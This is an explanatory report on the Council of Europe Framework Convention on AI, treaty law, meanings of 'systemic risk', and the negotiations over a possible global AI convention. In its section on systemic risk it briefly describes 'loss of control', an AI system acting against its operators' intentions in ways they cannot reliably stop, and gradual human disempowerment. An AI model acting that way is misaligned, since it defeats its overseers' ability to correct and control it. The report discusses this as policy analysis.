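# A global AI convention on systemic risk and the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI

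## Treaties, voluntary instruments and the meaning of systemic AI risk

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (AI) is the first legally binding international treaty on the technology, and is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. A global AI convention would be another treaty, open to every state and focused on AI dangers that no country can contain alone. Some governments, UN officials and researchers want such a convention, but states have not yet adopted one.

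As far as public records show, no AI treaty is binding yet. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's status page for the treaty, listed 21 signatories in October 2026 but only one ratification, by the EU. The convention needs five to take effect. Late in the same year, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. A "framework" could be a treaty or something much looser, and much of the debate is about which one governments should write.

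### What makes a text binding

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A document's title is therefore a poor guide to whether it is a treaty. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* gives the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong as an example of a "declaration" that is a full treaty, and the 1992 Rio Declaration as one whose signatories meant only to state aspirations. The difference depends on whether the states intended to create legal rights and duties, which the guide acknowledges can be hard to establish.

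A text that states do not intend to be legally binding is a voluntary instrument, which lawyers also call soft law. Voluntary instruments include declarations, codes of conduct and pledges. One example is the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU endorsed at the first AI safety summit in 2023. Voluntary texts sometimes become binding later. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not binding at first, but parts of it became customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states have long treated them as binding.

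In September 2026, several top executives brought together by US President Donald Trump signed an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* described as mainly about self-regulation. This agreement would not be a treaty even if it carried penalties, because companies cannot conclude treaties.

### The life of a treaty

The first step in making a treaty is negotiation. For the Council of Europe convention, this took two years in a committee of the 46 member states, the EU and 11 non-members, including the United States and the Vatican, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

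Adoption then fixes the wording. By default, every state that helped draft the text must agree to it, but an international conference can adopt a treaty by a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting. An international organisation usually acts through one of its own organs. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, made up of the members' foreign ministers, adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024. Under the two-thirds rule, a UN conference could adopt a global AI treaty over the objections of the United States or China, but under United Nations rules the treaty would create no obligations for either country without its consent.

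Signing a treaty is usually not the decisive step in joining it. Most multilateral treaties provide for signature "subject to ratification", and according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a state that signs on those terms takes on no positive legal duties. Its signature authenticates the text and signals that it intends to move towards ratification.

Ratification is the act that commits a state to a treaty. People often confuse it with the vote in a national parliament. A country's constitution may require that vote, but the state is committed internationally only when its government deposits a formal document with the treaty's depositary, the office that keeps the records. The European Parliament, for example, voted 455 to 101 for a recommendation to ratify, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*,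 but the EU committed itself only on 15 May 2026, when it ratified at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The time between signature and ratification allows governments to get domestic approval and pass any laws they need. There is generally no deadline, so a state can remain a signatory for decades without ratifying.

A state that did not sign a treaty can often join later by accession, a single step with the same legal effect as ratification. Treaties differ greatly in how freely they allow this. Under the convention text published by the Council of Europe (2024), a non-member state that took no part in the drafting can accede only after the convention has entered into force, by invitation and with the consent of every existing Party.

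Entry into force is the date on which a treaty starts to bind the states that have ratified it. If the drafters set no conditions for it, every negotiating state must first consent to be bound, so nearly all large treaties set a number of ratifications, and some also specify which states must be among them. The Council of Europe convention requires five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. Ratification by the EU would count towards the five but not as one of those three. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. For example, a fifth ratification on 10 January 2027 would bring it into force on 1 May. Strict conditions can delay a treaty almost indefinitely. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, some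 of which have never ratified it.

Parties to the Council of Europe convention will meet in a Conference of the Parties, and each must report within two years of joining on what it has done to implement the convention. The Parties can also amend the text. Under Article 28, an amendment takes effect only once all Parties have accepted it, so one government can delay it for the rest. This is stricter than the default rule in the general law of treaties, under which an amendment binds the Parties that accept it and leaves the others under the old version.

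### What a signatory already owes

Signing does have one legal consequence. Under Article 18 of the United Nations convention, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". The duty lasts until the state ratifies or makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The United States ended its duty in this second way in 2002, when it told the UN that it would not join the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which it had signed two years earlier. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, unless entry into force is unduly delayed.

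How much Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties restricts a state between signature and ratification depends on the treaty. If two countries sign an agreement to return a painting, the one holding it may not burn it before ratification. The Council of Europe convention has the broader purpose of keeping the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and a signatory that passes no AI legislation has probably not defeated that purpose. Article 18 might restrict signatories more under a global convention with hard limits. If a state signed a cap on the size of AI training runs and then hurried to finish a larger run before the cap took effect, lawyers could argue that it had broken its duty under Article 18. The outcome would depend on the treaty's wording, and Article 18 has no enforcement mechanism of its own.

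### Reservations and declarations

A state that wants to join a treaty without accepting all of it can make a reservation, a statement on signing or ratifying that excludes or changes the legal effect of certain provisions for that state. A declaration usually only explains how the state understands the text, but one that purports to remove an obligation is a reservation, whatever the state calls it. A treaty can forbid reservations or permit only specified ones, and no reservation may contradict the treaty's object and purpose.

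The Council of Europe convention permits only one reservation, for federal states whose constitutions leave some of the subject to their regions. It gives states more flexibility over private companies. Article 3 obliges each Party to address the risks from companies' AI activities, but lets it choose between applying the convention's principles and obligations to those activities and taking "other appropriate measures". Each Party must state its choice in a declaration.

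Overheid.nl reproduces three of these declarations. Norway and the EU chose to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, and the EU named its AI Act as the means. Ukraine opted for other appropriate measures, which it did not specify. A Party may change its declaration at any time. The declarations therefore determine what form a real obligation will take, which goes beyond clarification. Other treaties use similar declarations. For example, a state ratifying the 2000 protocol on children in armed conflict must deposit a binding declaration of its minimum age for voluntary recruits, according to the United Nations handbook.

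### Framework conventions and protocols

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI and most ideas for a global treaty follow a design from environmental law. States first agree on a framework convention, which sets aims, principles and institutions. They negotiate the specific, burdensome duties later in protocols, which are treaties that each state ratifies separately. A government can therefore join the framework without knowing what the protocols will contain, and can choose not to join them.

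The ozone treaties are the success story. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985, distinct from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties) committed states to research, monitoring and the exchange of information, but did not limit any chemicals. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required its parties to halve their production and consumption of the main ozone-destroying gases by the end of the century, with trade measures against countries that did not join. The protocol also lets its parties tighten the schedules for chemicals already on its list by a vote that binds them all, without new ratifications.

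The climate treaties used the same design but achieved much less. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 set the aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate and created a yearly conference. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for industrialised countries, but it did not enter into force until 2005, and the United States signed it but never ratified it. In 2015 the parties adopted the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target.

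The United Nations guide says protocols of this kind make treaty-making simpler and faster. The two histories suggest only that a framework makes the first step easier and gives states a standing forum to negotiate the next one, and that whether they take that next step depends on how burdensome the duties are and who gains by staying out.

Supplementary protocols could offer a way round the Council of Europe convention's amendment rule. The preamble recognises the treaty's "framework character" and that further instruments may supplement it, and the Conference of the Parties is responsible for considering such additions. A protocol on the most capable AI models would bind the states that ratified it without having to wait for the rest. However, the convention has no procedure for adopting a protocol, whereas the 1985 ozone convention has an article on this.

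### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

People who call for a treaty on "systemic AI risk" use the phrase for at least three different kinds of risk, which would lead to different treaties.

One meaning of systemic risk is the legal definition in Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act. It covers risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which are models able to perform a wide range of tasks. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of products built on the models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve.

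Regulators cannot easily measure any of that before a model is in use, so the Act adds a proxy. It presumes high-impact capabilities in a model whose training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary additions and multiplications that a computer performs. A common rule of thumb puts the training total at

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^24, just under the line. With 400 billion parameters and the same text it comes to 3.6 × 10^25, well over. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users. Developers of designated models must test them, assess and reduce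 systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

This meaning is precise and rather narrow. It excludes a specialised system for designing proteins, however dangerous, because such a system is not general-purpose. "Systemic" in the Act is also distinct from "high-risk", a label for certain uses of AI, such as screening job applicants.

A second use comes from finance, where systemic risk means that one institution's failure brings down others through unpaid debts, shared investments or panic. The AI counterpart is a flaw in a model that thousands of hospitals, banks and power companies rely on. An ordinary software fault caused similar disruption in July 2024, when a defective update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours and grounded flights in several countries. Systemic risk in this sense depends on how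 widely people rely on a system and how tightly its users are connected. A widely used but mediocre model can be more of a systemic risk than a more capable one in a laboratory, which is nearly the reverse of the EU's test.

The third use covers slow changes to society as a whole, such as mass unemployment, the concentration of power in a few firms or governments, and the gradual loss of human influence over events. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over economies and states without any AI system seizing power, because those institutions would need human work and consent less and less. Writers who use the phrase this way often contrast systemic risk with loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop. The first International AI Safety Report (2025), which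 a panel of scientists wrote for some 30 governments, classified loss of control under "malfunctions" and labour-market disruption under "systemic risks". But the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, from the same year, lists loss of control as a systemic risk. Two officials could therefore agree that a convention should cover systemic risk but disagree about whether it should cover loss of control.

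The choice of meaning also changes what a treaty would have to do. The EU's sense leads to duties for a handful of developers. The financial sense leads to rules for the many organisations that use AI, so that they have backups and don't all depend on one supplier. The social sense extends to employment, tax and competition policy, which governments seldom let treaties decide.

From here on, "systemic risk" means a risk of large-scale harm that spreads across sectors or borders. This includes cascading failures, loss of control where the harm would spread in this way, and the slower social changes, though few of the treaty proposals concentrate on those changes. The EU's legal term is identified as such wherever it is meant.

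### The three positions

The first position is to build on the Council of Europe convention by bringing it into force, widening its membership and adding protocols for the risks it covers only lightly. The second is to negotiate a new global convention, open to all states from the start and written for systemic risk. The third is to do without a new treaty and rely on voluntary instruments, national laws, shared technical standards and direct talks between the countries where the most capable AI is made.

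## What the Council of Europe convention requires

Most of the 36 articles in the Council of Europe convention set an aim and leave the method to each government. The usual wording is that a Party shall "adopt or maintain" measures. According to the explanatory report issued with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), this means a state can comply by keeping laws it already has. A measure can also be something less than a law, such as administrative guidance or an agreement under which an industry regulates itself. The explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but it gives a detailed account of what the negotiators intended.

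The convention creates no new human rights. Article 4 requires each Party to keep AI activities consistent with the human-rights obligations it already has, which vary by country. The European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 binds every member of the Council of Europe but not the United States, which signed the AI convention in 2024 and has ratified only some of the UN's human-rights treaties. Article 4 can therefore require more of Norway than of the United States.

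### Which systems, and whose

Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers, from its input, how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The drafters wanted different countries' AI rules to share a vocabulary, so they took the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy economies that had revised it in November 2023. The convention does not apply to ordinary software that only carries out rules people wrote in full, because such software does not infer how to generate its outputs.

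Article 2's definition of an AI system leaves out some software that has done serious harm. In the second half of the 2010s, Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across fortnights. The definition would probably not have covered Robodebt, because the harm came from a fixed formula.

For systems that qualify, the convention covers the whole "lifecycle", which the drafters took to run from planning and data collection through testing and use to retirement. How strictly it applies depends on who is responsible for the activity. Under Article 3(1)(a), each Party must apply the convention to public authorities, which the drafters understood to include public bodies at every level down to the municipality. The same rule covers private actors working on an authority's behalf, so a ministry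 cannot avoid the duties by hiring a contractor.

For all other private actors, the protection depends on which option each Party chooses under Article 3(1)(b). Suppose a bank uses AI to turn down loan applicants. If its government has chosen to apply the convention's principles and obligations, the applicants should get the protection of Chapters II to VI (Articles 4 to 22). If the government has chosen "other appropriate measures", it must still address the risk, but the convention's drafters accepted voluntary measures as one way of doing so. A code of conduct from the banks' trade association might be enough. The drafters expected these governments to develop their approach over time, but the convention sets no deadline.

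Article 3 also contains three exclusions, two of which cover national defence and national security. The treaty excludes national defence entirely, using wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute. A Party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out, but it may choose to. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human-rights law. The convention still covers ordinary police work when national security is not at stake, and dual-use systems insofar as their intended use is unrelated to national security. Article 3 does not designate anyone to check a government's claim that a system falls under the national security exclusion.

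The convention does not cover research and development on a system until the system is available for use, unless testing it could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A trial of face recognition on a real crowd would presumably count as such testing. Parties must still exchange relevant information, "as appropriate", about risks that have arisen in research. The drafters also intended that, once a system is available, its design and development should in principle comply with the convention, so a developer who ignored the convention while building a system could have problems when releasing it.

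### Democracy and the seven principles

Article 5 requires parties to take measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes, including the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. Parties must also seek to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. The drafters' examples include cybersecurity against foreign interference in elections and measures against disinformation. They added that the article does not change existing standards on freedom of expression, so it gives governments no new power over political speech.

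Chapter III then sets out seven principles. Article 6 tells each Party to implement them in a manner appropriate to its own legal system.

| Article | Principle | What each Party must do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Human dignity and individual autonomy | Take measures to respect both |
| 8 | Transparency and oversight | Ensure adequate requirements for each context, including on identifying AI-generated content |
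| 9 | Accountability and responsibility | Ensure that someone answers for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| 10 | Equality and non-discrimination | Act with a view to ensuring equality, and take measures aimed at overcoming inequalities |
| 11 | Privacy and personal data | Ensure that laws and standards protect personal data and that individuals have effective safeguards |
| 12 | Reliability | Take measures, "as appropriate", to promote reliability and trust in outputs |
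| 13 | Safe innovation | Enable supervised test environments, "as appropriate"; the article only "calls upon" Parties to do this |

The verbs get weaker towards the bottom of the table. A Party must *ensure* accountability but only *promote* reliability, which the drafters took to include robustness, safety, security and accuracy. Article 12, on reliability, is therefore the closest of the principles to a rule on technical safety, but its wording is among the softest in the chapter.

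Even the firmer principles leave room for argument. On transparency, the drafters acknowledged that the people who design an AI system often cannot trace how it reached a particular result, so a Party's duty to explain results is a matter of degree. A list of the factors the system takes into account might be an adequate explanation. Governments must also weigh openness against trade secrets, privacy and national security. The explanatory report is more concrete on equality, where it lists several sources of bias: the developers' own stereotypes, the underlying model, unrepresentative training data, the conditions in which people use the system, and users' tendency to accept its output without question. A Party that checks only the training data therefore falls short of what the drafters intended.

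Chapter VI also requires Parties to take due account of the needs of children and people with disabilities, seek to have important questions about AI discussed in public, and promote digital skills. The article on children and disability refers to domestic law partly because some states that might join, including the United States, have not ratified the UN treaties on those groups. Articles 21 and 22 confirm that the convention does not reduce any existing protection and that a Party may provide wider protection.

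### Remedies and procedural safeguards

Articles 14 and 15 deal with people whom an AI system has affected or soon will. Each Party must ensure accessible and effective remedies for human-rights violations that result from AI, to the extent that its international obligations require them. The drafters recognised that a right to complain is of little use to someone who does not know that software was involved. Article 14 therefore requires the state to ensure that relevant information about a system is documented and provided to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected. The information must be sufficient for them to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed", and they must have an effective way to complain to a competent authority.

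These information duties apply only to systems that could "significantly affect" human rights. Each Party decides what "significantly affect" and "substantially informed" mean, subject to its existing human-rights obligations. A government that reads both phrases narrowly could exclude many systems from these duties without openly breaking the treaty.

Where a system has a significant impact on human rights, Article 15 requires effective procedural guarantees. The explanatory report, not the article itself, says that these should, for instance, include human review of a decision before or after it takes effect. It adds that, where appropriate, the reviewer should have the necessary competence, training and authority, and that the system should have built-in limits it cannot override. Article 15 also requires parties to seek to ensure that people dealing with an AI system know they are not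 dealing with a human. This duty would probably apply to a chatbot on a government website, but it would not apply to a covert police operation, because disclosure would defeat the operation's purpose.

### Managing risk, and deciding on a ban

Article 16 of the convention requires each Party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A government can sort systems into risk classes by law, require the organisations responsible for them to assess the risks, or do both.

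An assessment starts with what the system is for and whose rights it might affect. The assessor then considers how severe and how probable any harm would be. The drafters also thought it important to ask how long the harm would last and whether anyone could reverse it. Where appropriate, the assessor hears from the people whose rights are at stake. The risks must then be prevented or reduced and, where appropriate, the system tested before its first use and after any significant modification. Monitoring continues once the system is running, and someone must document the risks, the actual and potential impacts, and how the organisation manages them. If harm occurs, the Party must seek to ensure an adequate response, and the record of what went wrong should inform the next round of the assessment.

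Vladislava Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reviews the available negotiating documents and concludes that the level of protection fell during drafting, including in this risk-based approach. The final wording fits her account, since it attaches "where appropriate" only to consultation and testing, probably the two elements most likely to reveal an unexpected problem.

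The article's last paragraph requires each Party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" or other appropriate measures for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Only the assessment is binding. Each Party decides for itself which uses are incompatible and whether to ban them, so a government that makes the assessment honestly and bans nothing has complied. The drafters advised keeping bans for unacceptable risks, looking first for ways to reduce the risk, and reviewing any ban so that the government can lift it if circumstances change. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits a list of practices in every member state.

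### HUDERIA, the optional method

Article 16 does not explain how a city or a company should carry out an assessment. The Council of Europe offers a method called HUDERIA, roughly short for human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, drew up the original proposal, and the committee that had negotiated the convention adopted the methodology in November 2024. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) describes it as guidance without legal effect. Parties may use all of it, part of it or a different method, and using it does not in itself fulfil the treaty.

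HUDERIA has four elements. The first is a context-based risk analysis (COBRA), in which a team describes the system's purpose, identifies who could be affected, and looks for risk factors in its intended application, design and deployment. The team makes a first estimate of the possible harm and then decides how much further work the system needs, and a low-risk system may need none. At this stage the team also answers "zero questions" about whether to build or use the system at all, such as whether existing methods would solve the problem better, whether the available data are good enough, and whether someone could misuse the system for another purpose.

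The team next engages stakeholders, where the risks justify it. It works out which groups have most at stake and least influence over the design. It is also supposed to consider how its members' own backgrounds might limit what they notice. The team then carries out a fuller risk and impact assessment, rating each possible harm by its scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long), reversibility and probability. Finally, it draws up a mitigation plan, with options in order of preference: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore people to their earlier position, or compensate them. The team repeats the process as the system and its surroundings change.

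HUDERIA has no formula for combining the four variables. Teams may use a numerical score, a risk matrix or plain judgement. This makes the method easy to adapt, but two teams could apply it correctly and still give the same system different ratings. It is better at helping people ask the right questions than at producing results that a regulator could compare across countries.

It is also unfinished. The drafting committee adopted detailed questions and examples for COBRA at its final plenary in November 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting* (2025). The organisation announced in February 2026 that its Committee of Ministers had approved them, but the ministers' deputies only "took note of" the material in the formal decision, recorded in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026). The April 2026 edition left the tools for stakeholder engagement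 and the guidance on roles and responsibilities for later that year. That work falls to a new steering committee on digital technologies, CDNET, which started in January 2026. CADE's *Council of Europe establishes new steering committee on emerging digital technologies* describes it as the convention's custodian.

### Running, changing and leaving the treaty

Once the convention is in force, its main body, the Conference of the Parties, can discuss problems, recommend interpretations, propose amendments and help to settle disputes. Its recommendations are not binding, though the drafters expected Parties to take them into account in good faith. The treaty sets no timetable for meetings. The Council of Europe's Secretary General calls them when necessary, and must do so if the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the Parties asks. The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus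 within twelve months of the convention's entry into force.

Each Party must explain, in its first report and in periodic reports after that, how it is applying the convention to public authorities and addressing the risks from private actors. The Conference decides the format, so the quality of the reports will depend partly on rules that have not been written yet. The treaty gives the Conference no power to send anyone to check the reports.

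Article 26 leaves day-to-day supervision to each Party, which must set up or designate at least one oversight mechanism. The mechanism must work independently and impartially and have the powers, expertise and resources it needs. It can be an existing body, such as a data protection authority. The drafters also allowed oversight functions inside government bodies, provided there is "a sufficient degree of distance" from the people they supervise. Article 26 is firmer than many of the principles in Chapter III, and in most countries it will probably matter more to ordinary people than the Conference does.

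The Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment before it goes to the Parties, which must accept it unanimously. A Party from outside the Council of Europe, such as Japan if it ratified, would have no seat on the committee but could block the amendment by refusing to accept it. The drafters meant this procedure for relatively minor technical changes and expected major ones to be made through amending protocols.

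The eleven states outside the Council of Europe that took part in the negotiations can sign and ratify the convention without an invitation. They are the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel, the Holy See, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Uruguay and Argentina. Every other non-member, including China, India and Brazil, can join only by accession, which requires an invitation. The Committee of Ministers must approve the invitation by a two-thirds majority and every Party must consent, so any one Party can block an applicant. Non-members that join must contribute to the cost of the Conference.

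According to the Council of Europe, every G7 member has signed the treaty. The EU has deposited its ratification, and the convention needs four more to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe member states. EU countries that become Parties will keep applying EU rules among themselves, as long as this doesn't undermine the convention's purpose or its full application to other Parties.

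The one permitted reservation lets a federal government accept the obligations in line with its constitution's division of powers, provided the convention still applies to the central government. Where the constitution leaves a matter to regions that are not obliged to legislate, the federal government has to inform the regions of the relevant provisions, recommend those provisions and encourage the regions to act on them. A Party can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and the withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period.

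The convention has no court, inspectorate or fines. Parties that disagree about its meaning must seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice, and the Conference can only advise them. Individuals cannot bring a complaint to any international body under the treaty. Companies face penalties only if national or EU law provides for them. Some other Council of Europe treaties have stronger enforcement. The European Convention on Human Rights has a court whose judgments bind states, and the 1987 convention against torture has a committee that visits prisons and police stations.

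### A wrongly stopped benefit

Suppose the convention is in force, and a city in one of the Parties buys software to detect benefit fraud. The supplier trained the software on past investigations, so it infers its results from data and meets the definition of an AI system in Article 2. The software gives every recipient of housing benefit a risk score. One recipient, a cleaner who has done nothing wrong, gets a high score because her hours are irregular and her income changes from month to month. A clerk stops her payment the same day.

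The treaty binds the state rather than the city, and the state must meet many of its obligations to her before the city starts using the software. By then, it must have applied the convention's requirements to municipalities and their suppliers, through legislation or other measures. Under those requirements, someone must examine the system for risks to people's rights. One risk here is that the system could treat irregular earnings as concealed earnings. Another is that, if past investigators concentrated on certain neighbourhoods or nationalities, a model trained on their files would learn to do the same. Articles 10 and 16 apply here. The convention requires testing only "where appropriate", but it is hard to see how a government could justify skipping it when an error can make someone lose their home. The state must also have an independent oversight mechanism, and rules on documentation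 that let authorised bodies see how the system works. If a federal state has made the permitted reservation and leaves welfare to its regions, its central government might only have to inform the regions and encourage them to act.

While the system is running, much of the protection depends on the clerk, who provides little if they stop a payment simply because the score is high. The drafters' guidance suggests that the reviewer should understand the system's limits and have the authority to disregard it, ideally before the money stops. The state's measures must also include monitoring, so that officials can detect a run of false alarms about people with irregular incomes. The cleaner probably has no right under Article 15 to know in advance that software is scoring her, because the disclosure rule covers people who interact with an AI system, such as a chatbot, and she never did.

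Once the payment has stopped, her strongest claim is under Article 14. She must have an effective way to complain and enough information to contest the decision. The city may reply that a human made the decision and the software only suggested it. That argument looks weak if the clerk acted on the score alone, but the state has some freedom to define "substantially informed". Because the article guarantees remedies only for human rights violations, her lawyer would also need to identify a right that the city violated. This should be possible in most Council of Europe states. The European Court of Human Rights has held since 2005 that a benefit to which a person is legally entitled can count as property, and discrimination or misuse of her data would involve other rights. An effective remedy would have to restore the payment and cover the arrears.

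The state's duties go beyond her case. It should make sure the error is documented and used to revise the risk assessment, which in practice means looking for other recipients with the same income pattern. If the government concludes that this kind of scoring is incompatible with human rights, it must consider a suspension or ban.

If the state has done none of this, the convention gives the cleaner no body outside her own country to complain to. Another Party could raise the matter as a dispute, but that is unlikely over one household's rent. She would have to go through the national courts and then, if they failed her, to the European Court of Human Rights under the 1950 convention. People have already used the rights in that convention against similar systems. In 2020, a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, which linked data from several public agencies to flag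 possible welfare fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to private life. Campaigners won that case without an AI treaty, but only after the system had been available to the authorities for years. The AI convention would mainly add the risk assessment, the records and the oversight body, which could catch such an error before anyone has to sue.

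## The case for building on the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe convention has a finished text and 21 signatures, and it needs four more ratifications to become law. Supporters of a new global convention would first have to get governments to agree on what to negotiate. For people who want binding rules soon, this difference is the main argument for building on the existing treaty. When the treaty opened for signature, Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council of Europe's Secretary General, called it "an open treaty with a potentially global reach" and hoped for quick ratification, as JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) reported.

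Her successor, Alain Berset, a former president of Switzerland, has argued the case with more urgency. In a TIME article that the Council of Europe quotes in a leaflet on the treaty, he warned that a world unable to agree on rules "will hand AI to those who answer to no one". At Davos in January 2026, Berset (2026), in *Digitalswitzerland WEF 2026 lunch event*, recalled that a year earlier many people had thought Europe was leading the race to regulate AI, the United States and China were leading the race to build it, and the two could coexist. A treaty that only Europeans join would leave that division in place, so the American, Canadian and Japanese signatures matter a great deal to its supporters.

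Supporters also like the treaty's legal foundations. In a speech at UN headquarters, Berset noted that in 1950 Alan Turing asked whether machines can think and the European Convention on Human Rights was signed. The AI treaty creates no new rights, so governments that join don't have to agree on new values. Judges in Europe have also spent decades interpreting the existing commitments on privacy, discrimination and fair trials.

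The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, emphasises the treaty's breadth. Its *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) highlights features including coverage of a system's entire lifecycle and openness to countries outside Europe. EU institutions have another reason to favour the treaty, which takes ideas from the AI Act to countries where the Act has no force. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought the EU had signed to "internationalise the AI Act", according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. This may deter governments that don't want to import EU rules.

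Supporters argue that the convention's general text need not become outdated, because it can be developed through the Conference of the Parties. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the negotiating committee, often compares AI with engines. After 200 years, governments are still adapting their rules for engine-driven machines, and they have harmonised the rules for aircraft, which cross borders, more than those for cars, which mostly stay local. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, he presents the convention as part of similar work on AI. On this view, a state can accept common principles now and adopt stricter shared rules later for the uses of AI that turn out to need them.

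### What the negotiators traded

The fullest account of the talks is *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), by Wade Hoxtell of the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank. Hoxtell drew on official documents, press reports and seven interviews from July and August 2025, with a government negotiator, two members of the bureau that steered the negotiating committee, a European Commission official, a civil-society representative, a company representative and an AI expert. He judged the treaty on three criteria: robustness (whether it can last and adapt), effectiveness (whether it can achieve its aims) and democracy (whether the process was inclusive, transparent and accountable).

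Seven anonymous interviews are thin evidence for Hoxtell's claims about what governments privately wanted, and some of those claims rest on one person. His criteria also overlap, because he counts wide membership towards both robustness and effectiveness. A concession that attracts signatories can therefore raise the effectiveness score while weakening the duties that score is supposed to measure. His account of who asked for what is still the best available, and it largely agrees with press reports from the time.

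Preparing for the convention took longer than negotiating it. In December 2020 an earlier committee concluded that a new binding treaty would be better than another voluntary text or a revision of old treaties. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, known as PACE, had called for a treaty "addressed to all stakeholders", possibly open to non-members, with mechanisms to ensure that governments implemented it. The negotiating committee first met in April 2022, but European Commission officials deliberately slowed it down. They were still negotiating the AI Act and did not want a treaty that contradicted it, and they had no mandate from the EU's member states until November 2022. Serious talks began in spring 2023 and ended in March 2024.

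The first trade-off was between a demanding text that few countries would join and a general one that many would. Germany, France, Spain and several other EU states preferred the general text. They gave up little, because the AI Act would bind them anyway and complying with it would satisfy the treaty. The United States, Canada, Japan and the UK also wanted flexibility, so the main governments agreed on this point and opposed the campaigners who asked for explicit bans and enforceable rights.

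Agreeing on rules for private companies was much harder. The Commission wanted an opt-out, under which the treaty would cover companies unless a state exempted them. The United States insisted on an opt-in, under which the treaty's principles would apply to companies only if a state chose. American negotiators said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for public bodies and contractors working on their behalf. Congress had passed no general AI law, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied mostly to federal agencies, so the negotiators had little domestic authority to promise more. Canada, Japan and the UK supported them. According to The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, the United States might have withdrawn from the talks without this concession, and the EU compromised.

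Negotiators adopted the opt-in with conditions. The Commission secured a requirement that every state declare how it will deal with private companies. The treaty also covers contractors by default, though this was an easy concession for Washington because the executive order already did the same. Hoxtell writes that the treaty exempts most private-sector activity, which is too strong because a state that does not opt in must still address the risks by other means. But the compromise suited companies. Their representatives said little in the talks, and their attendance fell considerably after the working draft of July 2023. American companies expected no new regulation from the treaty, and European ones would have to comply with the AI Act regardless.

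The two sides reversed positions on national security, which the United States wanted the treaty to cover and the EU did not. EU governments had just insisted that the AI Act leave out national security, which the EU's founding treaties reserve to them. They gave the Commission no mandate to negotiate on it, and the United States eventually gave way. Campaigners who opposed the exclusion obtained only wording that requires national security activities to respect international law.

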